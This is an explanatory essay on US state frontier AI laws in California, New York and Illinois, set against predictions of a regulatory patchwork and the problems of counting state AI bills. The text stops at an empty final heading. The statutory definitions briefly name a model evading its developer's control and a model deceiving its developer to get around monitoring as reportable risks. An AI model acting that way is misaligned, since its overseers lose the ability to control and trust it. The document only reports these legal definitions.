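# Patchwork or Convergence: How US State Frontier AI Laws Turned Out

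## What a state frontier AI law is, and which states have one

A state frontier AI law is a state statute that places duties on companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a full law of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers the same three states. The three laws follow the same template. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits the risk of a catastrophe. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model and notify the state within a fixed time when something goes seriously wrong. The state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if a developer fails to meet any of these duties or breaks its own framework. No state official approves or rejects a model before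 release.

From the start, industry groups and federal officials warned that state frontier AI laws would become a patchwork, with fifty states writing fifty sets of rules for the same few models. Supporters of state action expected California to set a standard that other states would adopt. Which forecast was more accurate depends partly on what counts as a frontier AI law, because states have also passed many other kinds of AI laws.

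### Which models and companies the laws cover

The core definitions are almost word for word the same in all three statutes: California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has a copy of the California law in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

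A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, regardless of speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months, but the model would count in both cases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which is a measure of hardware and appears nowhere in the statutory definitions.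 The total also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by counting only the first training run.

Computing power is a stand-in for the dangerous abilities that worry legislators. They took the idea of a training threshold from a since-rescinded executive order by President Biden. A threshold lets a company work out before training begins whether the law will apply, but it becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a sign that a given level of performance now takes less computing power than it did. A model below the line today may therefore match an older one above it. Expecting this, California's legislators told the state's Department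 of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after, though only the legislature can change the number.

The laws sort companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the heaviest duties, including the framework, and the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only from them. A small start-up that trained a frontier model would still have to provide a basic transparency report and report incidents. The laws impose no duties on a company that only licenses someone else's model, even a bank with billions in revenue.

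Two more definitions do much of the work. *Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
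- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

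A *critical safety incident* is an event that the developer must report. Three kinds require that someone has been harmed: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) resulting in death or injury, and loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury. The fourth kind, which can occur before anyone is harmed, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

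### How they differ from other state AI laws

Most state AI laws govern what people do with AI systems. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to software if a reasonable person might be fooled, and to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination, which can occur when software helps decide whom to hire. Among other things, Texas banned intentionally using AI to produce certain kinds of deepfake pornography. The law firm Venable's overview, *State AI Laws Continue Evolving in 2025* (2025), covers these laws alongside California's frontier law and concludes that regulation is fragmented.

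That seems right for AI law as a whole, but it tells us rather little about frontier law. Frontier statutes address rare, enormous harms, unlike the frequent, individual harms that hiring statutes address. Their duties fall on the handful of companies that train the models, and cover even models those companies use only in-house. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* makes the same distinction between New York's act and the usual state bills on bias and consumer matters. A company can be subject to both kinds of law. For example, one that trains a frontier model and also sells a companion chatbot built on it must comply with California's frontier law for the model and SB 243 for the chatbot.

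People on both sides of the argument about a patchwork blur this distinction. Differences among state rules on chatbots or hiring are evidence of a patchwork in those fields, but not that a developer faces conflicting rules on catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three statutes on catastrophic risk as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national compliance standard. This is one law firm's judgment, made in the summer of 2026, before two of the three laws had taken effect.

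### From a veto to three statutes

The first serious attempt at a state frontier AI law was California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in 2024, but many in the industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill went much further than any state frontier AI law enacted since. It would have placed obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing power, as well as on developers. Its most disputed provision, the "kill switch", would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including its copies. CSIS found that none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a kill switch.

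When Newsom issued the veto, he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to lead a report on how California should govern frontier AI. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on June 17, 2025.

The report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill. Its reasoning is roughly that nobody yet has good evidence on how likely the worst harms are, and that the companies hold most of the evidence that exists. Legislators may act too late if they wait for proof, but detailed technical rules written now may be wrong. A sensible first step is therefore to bring out more evidence by having companies publish what they do about risk, letting outsiders check it, protecting the jobs of employees who speak up, and having incidents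 reported to the government. Bommasani and colleagues cited tobacco and oil as precedents, because companies in those industries had misrepresented what they knew about the harm of their products while the public debated it without that information. They added that AI companies do not necessarily share those motives.

They also addressed the patchwork problem. They wrote that states could try new policies "while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions", because differing standards raise costs for developers. The advice California drew on therefore already included the concern that opponents later raised against state laws.

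Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put much of this into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. SB 53 largely turned this existing industry practice into a duty that the state can enforce, which helps explain why it became law when SB 1047 had not. CSIS saw the same pattern across the states, with the most demanding proposals stalling and the ones close to industry practice becoming law.

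New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, which in New York is a follow-up law that changes a bill the governor has signed on that condition. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one whose definitions match California's, so much of the 2025 commentary on RAISE describes a text that never took effect.

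Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Capitol News Illinois quoted him as saying, "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation." Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

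| State | Law | Governor signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

Illinois developers' duties will start in two stages. From January 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and follow the whistleblower rules. Incident reporting appears to start then too, since the Act gives no later date for it.

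In December 2026, only California's law is operating. Developers have had to comply with a state frontier AI law for less than a year, and none has yet had to comply with two at once. Official information is limited even in California. Incident reports there are exempt from public records requests, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing anonymized summaries of them until January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, treats the basic choices as still open, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

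### The federal setting

Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI statute. In 2025 it considered including a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package, but dropped the moratorium. California, New York and Illinois all completed their laws after that. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and instructed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws and make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Proposals for a federal statute followed in 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that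 would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House draft in June. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws and let the federal government stop the release of dangerous models.

Whether any of this displaces a state law depends on preemption, the constitutional rule that valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, or a court can find a state rule invalid because it conflicts with a federal one. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency authority over the matter. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch and doesn't by itself void a state statute. Trump therefore used his order to send the task force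 to court and to direct his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The only law the order names is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But two of its instructions are relevant to frontier AI laws, which mostly require disclosure. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. He also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

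States can also preempt local laws. California barred local governments from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and overrode any adopted since the start of 2025. Illinois made regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot do it themselves.

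## What each side predicted and the reasoning behind it

People were warning of a patchwork before any state had a frontier AI law. The loudest warnings were about AI laws of all kinds, and only a quieter group meant frontier model bills specifically.

### Warnings about state AI laws in general

In November 2025, while House Republicans were looking for a way to put preemption into a must-pass defense bill, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Axios, *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*, 2025). He predicted that without a single standard, China would easily catch up (Rumage, *Trump Wants to Stop AI Regulation. These States Have Other Ideas*, 2025). His one example of overregulation was states trying to embed "DEI ideology" in models, which no frontier statute does. On December 8 he wrote that AI would be "destroyed in its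 infancy" if fifty states were involved in the rules and the approval process (LexisNexis, *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?*, 2025).

Three days later Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws. At the ceremony he said developers could forget it if they needed fifty approvals from fifty states, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. No state frontier law has required a developer to get approval for a model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, described "50 states running in 50 different directions". He counted more than 1,000 bills and more than 100 enacted laws on AI of all kinds, and said a quarter of the activity was in California, New York and Illinois, the three states that now have frontier laws.

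Trump wrote in the order, as printed in the Federal Register, that state-by-state regulation "by definition" creates a patchwork. Read literally, the claim would be true whatever the states did, even if all fifty legislatures passed the same statute word for word, so it isn't a prediction. He made a claim that can be checked later in the same section, where he complained of "50 discordant" standards.

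*Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced a passage from an earlier draft of the order that criticized California for recently enacting a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The law is SB 53, a frontier law. The passage is not in the signed order.

Business groups gave the same broad warning. On the day of the signing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised Trump in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) and said that fragmented state laws could deprive small businesses of useful tools. OpenAI (2025) had warned in August of a patchwork of "some subset of the 1,000" bills then in state legislatures. The phrase doesn't specify how large the subset is or how much of it concerns frontier models.

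### Warnings about frontier laws

The narrower warnings drew less attention but are the ones worth testing. In August 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto of California's first frontier bill, arguing that it was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

By the following summer New York had a bill too, and the worry had become that state laws would conflict. In *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) wrote to Governor Hochul on behalf of NetChoice, an internet trade association, and predicted a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" and an "untenable compliance nightmare". In August the Consumer Technology Association, which runs the CES electronics show, asked Newsom to reject SB 53 and four other AI bills. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on AI Legislation* (2025) warned specifically of a "state patchwork of model-level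 regulation" and pointed to the bill awaiting Hochul's decision. That same week Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, told Hochul to veto RAISE. Its *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) predicted "conflicting, duplicative, and expensive rules".

After Newsom signed SB 53, Day (2025) welcomed some of the law's transparency in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* but objected to state-by-state regulation of AI models. In November, Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million from AI industry backers, opened a campaign against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of RAISE. Its leaders called the bill "a clear example of the patchwork", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025).

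Most of these people were reacting to bills that changed before they became law. Hedger wrote about a version of RAISE that never took effect. The Consumer Technology Association objected mainly to SB 53's requirement for third-party audits, which California's legislators removed within weeks. It would be unfair to judge the critics on predictions about the burden of provisions that legislators later dropped, perhaps because of their criticism. Their prediction that states would write conflicting rules can still be judged, since it did not depend on the details of any one bill.

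OpenAI's letter to Newsom of August 11, 2025 is harder to assign to one side. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, warned of duplication and inconsistency between state frontier safety rules and those of other democracies. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. But he also wrote that California is most effective "when it sets the path for other states and countries". By July 2026, OpenAI was describing the three state laws as steps toward a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

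### The patchwork argument, step by step

Few of the critics spelled out their reasoning in full. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. Congress passes no national law, so many state legislatures act.
2. Each legislature drafts its own bill, with its own sponsors, lobbyists and compromises.
3. The duties therefore differ between states in ways that matter to a developer.
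4. A developer has to comply everywhere, so its costs go up with each new state.
5. Those costs slow AI development, hurt small companies most and help China.

All five claims are empirical, though some are much easier to check. Anyone can count the legislatures that acted and compare what they wrote. Checking whether they drafted independently requires some legislative history. The claim about costs depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what kinds of differences the laws contain, because some differences cost a company almost nothing.

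The claim about slower development has the least support. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), two officials of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the fullest case for it in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argued that compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups, which often lack even a general counsel. Their main figure comes from a study of Europe's privacy law, after which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. That may well show that compliance is harder for small firms, but it doesn't show that fragmentation is costly, since the European law replaced differing national laws with a single regulation. In *The Evidence Gap* (April 2026), Ramaswamy and Perault conceded that judges weighing the costs and benefits of state AI laws almost never have the data to do it well.

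The emphasis on start-ups also fits frontier laws badly. According to Rumage, even the original RAISE bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on training. The three final statutes impose their heaviest duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Perault and Ramaswamy's best reply concerns open models. A small developer can build on someone else's model or release its own for anyone to download, and under the first version of RAISE, that developer could have faced a New York claim over what a stranger did there with the model.

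Two other arguments often accompany the patchwork warning, and the first is constitutional. In a post quoted in Goodwin's *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025), Sacks argued that a model developed in one state, trained in another and delivered over the internet is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to the federal government. If he is right, even a single state law intrudes on federal authority, however closely it matches other states' laws.

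The other is that the strictest state will end up making policy for everyone. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, warned that the "most restrictive States should not be allowed to dictate national AI policy". The November draft combined this with the patchwork argument in one sentence, as Hendrix (2025) noted in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* predicted both that companies could face fifty safety standards with fifty reporting agencies and that California could effectively set the rules for the country.

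The fears of fragmentation and of Californian dominance conflict, because if California sets the rules for the whole country, companies in practice follow one set of rules. Both fears can come true only if many states write different rules and companies respond by following the strictest provision of each. Evidence that the states converged would refute the fear of fragmentation and support the fear of Californian dominance. It will not persuade critics who say "patchwork" but mean "too strict", and perhaps it shouldn't, because they have reason to dislike either outcome.

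### What supporters of state laws expected

Hardly anyone on the other side defended a patchwork. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of California legislators opposed the proposed federal moratorium in writing but conceded "the undesirability of a 'patchwork'" of disparate state rules (California State Assembly, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them. Bores took the same view of RAISE, telling Transformer that the best version would be federal but that "the optimal version is one that exists" (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

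They also predicted that others would copy California. Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the state's position in technology let it offer a "blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". His office's press release said that SB 53 "presents a model for the nation to follow" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). In the same release, Wiener said that California was once again stepping up as a global leader on innovation and safety.

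None of them said very clearly who would follow California's lead. It could be other states, Congress, or companies that apply Californian rules everywhere. Newsom seems to have had Congress most in mind. He wrote of pressing the federal government to act, and asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any federal standard that was at least as protective, so that companies would not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". SB 53 allows for this in a limited way by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as a way to comply with the incident-reporting duty. According to Rumage, OpenAI called this kind of provision a "pathway to harmonization".

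The sponsors of New York's RAISE bill took California's law as a reason for their own state to act. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*, likened their bill to it and said the California law had shown that safeguards on advanced AI were both necessary and possible. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought two major states might end up with aligned rules, which might help the laws withstand federal preemption. Axios, in *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), thought the law could inspire other states and so put pressure on Congress.

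Supporters had fairly simple reasons to expect other states to copy California's law. Most of the companies are in California, including 32 of the 50 leading AI firms by the governor's count. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office also stressed that a law based on the companies' own promises would keep any of them from gaining by breaking those promises. A legislator in another state could adopt such a text with little opposition. Like the critics' predictions, these were empirical claims, and at the time the supporters had no more proof than the critics did.

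### Vogel's California effect and Bradford's conditions

Long before AI laws, the Berkeley political scientist David Vogel described how a large, rich jurisdiction with strict rules pulls others toward strictness. His 1995 book *Trading Up* named this the California effect and contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which states compete for companies by loosening their rules. His main example was car exhaust. Federal law lets California set stricter limits than the national ones, and carmakers could not afford to give up Californian buyers. Once they had paid to design cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same standard elsewhere and some reason to want it, since it would put the same cost on rivals. Other states adopted California's limits, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard toward them.

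People who apply the car case to AI tend to forget that the Clean Air Act lets a state keep the national standard or adopt California's, but not write a third one. Congress ruled out a patchwork of exhaust limits by statute, but it has not done so for frontier AI laws, so if the states converge there, they do it by choice.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, built on Vogel's work in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, to explain why companies so often apply European Union rules worldwide. She distinguishes spread by law, where other governments copy a rule, from spread by practice, where companies follow it everywhere even though only one government requires it. She argues that spread by practice requires five conditions. Frontier AI in California meets some of them far better than others.

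The jurisdiction's **market** must be too valuable for companies to leave. California clearly meets this condition. It would be the world's fourth-largest economy if it were a country, and a general-purpose AI company that refused to serve it would also be giving up its home market.

The government needs **regulatory capacity**, meaning the expertise and power to enforce its rules. California is weaker here. Lehane told Newsom that federal and European bodies can do safety testing "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need classified knowledge. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring disclosure, which takes less expertise to police than a safety standard. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a company that complies probably does so for reasons other than the fine.

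**Stringency.** The rule has to be stricter than what companies would otherwise face, or there is nothing to spread. This is the most doubtful of the five. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its analysis of the nearly final bill, and listed the concessions legislators had made to opponents. They had removed the independent audits planned from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Companies would also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted more amendments.

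Bradford calls customers who cannot move "inelastic targets." A rule on investment funds may drive the funds abroad, but consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the rule wherever its offices are. This holds for AI companies that sell to the public, as long as the law covers models offered in the state as well as those built there. Moving its headquarters to Austin would not free a developer from rules that apply because it has users in California.

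A company may make one version of a product for California and another for everyone else if it can do so cheaply. But a developer would not repeat a training run for each state when one run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A published safety framework is even harder to limit to one state, since readers in Ohio can open the same web page as readers in Los Angeles. Developers can, however, send filings, fees and incident reports only to Sacramento, so they are unlikely to extend those practices to other states unless the law requires it.

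Perault and Ramaswamy, who argued against state laws, provide the best evidence on the last two conditions. They discuss *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The justices noted that farmers could run the whole farm to California's standard, keep a separate line of pigs for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy replied that an AI developer can hardly keep its model out of a given state and can't limit its safety disclosures to risks in one state. They meant this as an objection, but if developers can neither leave a state nor split the product, their remaining option is to comply everywhere, as Bradford predicted.

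So conditions favor companies applying California's rules nationwide, but the rules may be too mild for anyone to see this happen. If SB 53 mostly required what leading companies already did, then finding them doing it in all fifty states tells us little about California's influence. Better evidence would come from duties that went beyond previous practice, and from companies that had made weaker promises or none.

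### Nested, additive and conflicting requirements

Critics used "inconsistent", "duplicative" and "contradictory" almost interchangeably. For a company's costs they are very different things.

*Nested* requirements differ only in strictness, so a developer that meets the strictest meets them all. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is shorter, as IAPP's *The new frontier* points out. A developer that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's. *Additive* requirements are separate duties that accumulate without conflicting. The developer still has to send one report to Sacramento and another to Albany, perhaps on different forms. *Conflicting* requirements cannot all be met by a single product or practice. Suppose one state required developers to publish the details of a cyberattack test and another banned publication because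 the details would help attackers. A developer would have to break one law or stop operating in one of the states.

A provision can be nested in one respect and additive in another, as the reporting deadlines are. How much costs grow with the number of states depends on the kind of difference between their laws. If all the differences were nested, a developer would pay about as much to comply with twenty state laws as with the strictest one alone. If duties are additive, it pays for the common core once, plus an extra amount for each state, which may cover a few hours of a lawyer's time or a full audit. If duties conflict, costs can jump because the company may need a second version of the product.

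Hedger's "contradictory" and Engine's "conflicting" are therefore strong claims, and a longer list of filings would not support them. Here, a patchwork means a set of laws whose differences make compliance materially harder than it would be under one national rule. A few conflicts would be enough to create one, and so would additive duties if they were numerous or individually expensive. Nested duties mostly wouldn't, although a company would have to revise its program each time a new state went further than the last. Nested duties also give the strictest state considerable power over everyone else, which is what the White House said it feared.

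### Tests for both predictions

With these distinctions one can say in advance what evidence should embarrass each side.

| Question | Would count against the patchwork warning | Would count against the California forecast |
|---|---|---|
| How many states enact a frontier law? | Only a handful | None after California |
| How alike are the texts? | Same thresholds, definitions and core duties | A different design in each state |
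| How do the differences interact? | Nearly all nested, or additive at low cost | Conflicts that no single practice can satisfy |
| What do companies do? | Run one compliance program for every state | Run separate programs, or withhold models from some states |
| Does alignment raise or lower strictness? | Little bearing, though a rise would support the fear of the strictest state | Later states settle for less than California requires |

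Trump's warning does not depend on there being exactly fifty state laws. A dozen laws of different designs would have confirmed it, and even three could if they clashed. A small number also counts against the more ambitious hopes, since more than a couple of states should follow a national model. If no state had acted after California, both forecasts would have failed, except for Newsom's hope that Congress would take up the idea.

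A low count is also hard to interpret because the people who warned of a patchwork were trying to prevent one, with veto letters, a $100 million super PAC and a threat to withhold federal broadband money. If legislators held back or copied California because of that pressure, the warning may have been right about what would have happened without it, though it would still be wrong as a description of what companies now face. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in February that the worst fears had not come true for frontier rules, and that developers were "not yet" facing the extra burden that supporters of preemption had expected. Only California and New York had laws at that point, so "not yet" was an important qualification.

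Similar texts don't prove that states were following California, either, because legislators may have drawn on a common source. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before SB 53 had its final form, that bills in Illinois and New York already aimed to make developers publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Drafters could also use the leading companies' voluntary frameworks. Better evidence would be a state that replaced its own, different text with California's wording.

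New York looks like such a state, and it also shows why strictness is hard to measure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the two states' approaches as markedly different at first and called New York's later alignment with California a "Sacramento Effect". New York became stricter than it was with no frontier law, but it may have ended up more lenient than the bill its legislature passed in June 2025. In that case, California's influence would have weakened New York's rules, the reverse of what Vogel described. A third baseline is what companies were doing voluntarily, which determines whether the public gained any protection at all. A supporter who claims a California effect in Vogel's sense has to specify at least one of these baselines and show that the rules became stricter relative to it.

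## Counting the bills and the laws

The biggest numbers in this argument are counts of AI bills of every kind. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 of them in the 2026 session, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) also reports more than 1,500 under consideration. Very few of them concern frontier models. Since the start of 2025, legislators in eleven states have introduced about sixteen frontier proposals, three of which have become full frontier statutes.

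### How trackers arrive at their totals

Each organization that counts AI bills uses its own definition of one. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, spoke of more than 1,000 state bills in 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills aimed at the private sector that year. The conference's figure for 2023 was 86, so the number of bills grew even under this narrower definition.

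Specialist trackers leave out more bills. LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs, carries a regular update on state AI bills that omits bills on government use, insurance, education, deepfakes and elections, among other subjects. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) excludes bills that apply only to government, set up a task force, or cover only one sector, such as employment. It had 55 active entries on March 3, 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite an estimate that, a month earlier, legislators had already introduced at least 240 new AI bills.

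Carry-over bills inflate the totals further. Many legislatures sit for two years at a time, and a bill that does not pass in the first year remains pending in the second. Michigan's frontier bill, HB 4668, dates from 2025, and a Massachusetts committee reported that state's frontier bill, S 2630, in October 2025. Both were on IAPP's active list in 2026, so anyone who adds up annual totals of pending bills will count them twice.

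Bill counts also depend on how they treat duplicates, because legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers and each copy gets its own number. In Illinois, SB 3312 and HB 4799 were Senate and House versions of one frontier bill, differing over which state office would receive incident reports. IAPP lists them on separate lines, while Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list covering five states, puts them on one. New York's RAISE Act is now a single frontier law but has four bill numbers, two for the act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and two for the amendment she signed in March 2026.

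Counting only signed laws removes most of the duplicates and brings the totals closer together. Goodwin cites a Stanford report's count of 150 AI-related laws enacted in 2025. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives 159 for the same year, from a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Brennen puts 37 data center laws in a separate category, and including them would bring the total to 196.

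Even a signed law may not require anything of a company. Virginia's HB 797 is on Steptoe's list of enacted restrictions on developers and deployers, but as Engine describes it, the law requires a state commission to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems. A single law can also cover as much as half a dozen separate ones. Connecticut's SB 5 counts as one law, though it has 39 sections on subjects ranging from companion chatbots to layoff notices.

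The counts nearly agree when the subject is narrow. Brennen found more than 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026 and 14 enacted. Engine found close to 100 introduced and at least a dozen enacted. This suggests that most of the disagreement over the big totals comes from differences in what counts as an "AI bill", not from careless counting.

### What a bill count measures

A count of introduced bills measures how much attention legislators are paying to a subject. It may also help predict future law, and companies have to pay people to follow the bills. But it is a poor measure of the rules a company must obey, since most bills fail. Brennen counted 109 laws enacted by July 1, 2026, and Engine counted 1,500 bills, which implies that about 7 percent had become law by then. This figure is rough because the two organizations use different criteria for what to count and several legislatures were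 still in session.

A count of AI bills also combines bills that add to a developer's obligations with bills that reduce them, which can make both look like part of the patchwork. Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would also have treated a developer as compliant if it accepted the European Union's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had asked California to do.

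Engine's article illustrates why the headline number is a poor guide to frontier rules. The group complains that a start-up operating in many states may have to follow different rules in each. But a few paragraphs later, under a heading about frontier rules coalescing, it reports that the states most central to AI development now share a template. Engine still objects to the template because start-ups build on the models it covers, but that objection would apply equally to a single federal law with the same rules.

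A low count of state laws is hard to interpret because people who feared a patchwork were trying to prevent one. Brennen found that 29 states had new AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, although the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. Federal pressure may have deterred some states. If the threat to withhold broadband money had been decisive, the states with the most to lose should have held back, but the evidence that they did depends entirely on California. States that had not legislated averaged $920.9 million in federal broadband funding, against $742.2 million for those that had. Brennen expected California to pass AI laws later in the year, and counting it among the states that had legislated reverses the order, with averages of $779.6 million for states without new laws and $873.7 million for states with them.

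Party control doesn't explain much either. By July, 61 percent of the states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law. Brennen thinks Trump's December 2025 order may have had a clearer effect on subject matter, since legislators moved toward child safety and data centers, two areas the order said the federal government should leave to the states. Frontier safety was not one of those areas, but New York and Illinois both completed frontier laws after the order.

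### Frontier bills on their own

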